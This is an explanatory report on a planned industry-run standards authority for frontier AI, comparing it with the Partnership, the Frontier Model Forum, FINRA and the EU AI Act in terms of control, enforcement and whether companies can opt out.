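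OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month the plan had changed. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relays a report that the three companies now meant to proceed without government oversight, because a draft executive order had not won enough support in the administration. They hoped to launch by early 2027.

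| Body | Who controls it | How it checks companies | Penalties | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Partnership | A board split between companies and public-interest bodies | Public reports, mostly on the industry as a whole | None | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of frontier models | No known inspections | No known fines | Yes |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not settled; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Standards for testing and incident reports; certified outside auditors | Not set out by late September 2026 | Yes, unless a law requires membership |
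| FINRA | A board with more public than industry members, under a federal agency | Examinations of firms | Fines, suspensions and bans | Generally not, if it deals in securities with the public |
| EU AI Act | Legislators and regulators | Demands for documents; evaluations of models | Fines and limits on market access | Only by staying out of the EU market |

Without government backing, the planned authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. FINRA can punish brokerage firms because the law makes it hard for them to operate without joining, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its work. A developer that disliked a test result from a voluntary authority could leave, just as it can leave the Partnership. But the authority could do more than the Partnership if its members gave it early access to their models and agreed in advance to delay the release of any model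 that failed its tests.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that companies pay for shared testing tools, but that only neutral, non-industry money fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". The Partnership would not meet that standard, since companies provided more than half of its revenue in 2025. The article also warns that a board's public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so even a public majority needs monitoring.

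The Partnership might still be useful to such an authority. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the public would distrust a body that tested for the risks that companies and security agencies feared but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The Partnership already works on these subjects with labour and civil rights groups, which the reported plan does not include.

Law differs from all of these arrangements because a company cannot resign from it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that even the EU's voluntary code is tied to compulsory duties in the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover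 of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, which makes compliance worthwhile even if a fine is unlikely.

Law has its own weaknesses, since legislators take years to agree and companies lobby them too. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. If the state adopts the plan, the monitors could learn things about a laboratory that the Partnership has to ask its partners to disclose.
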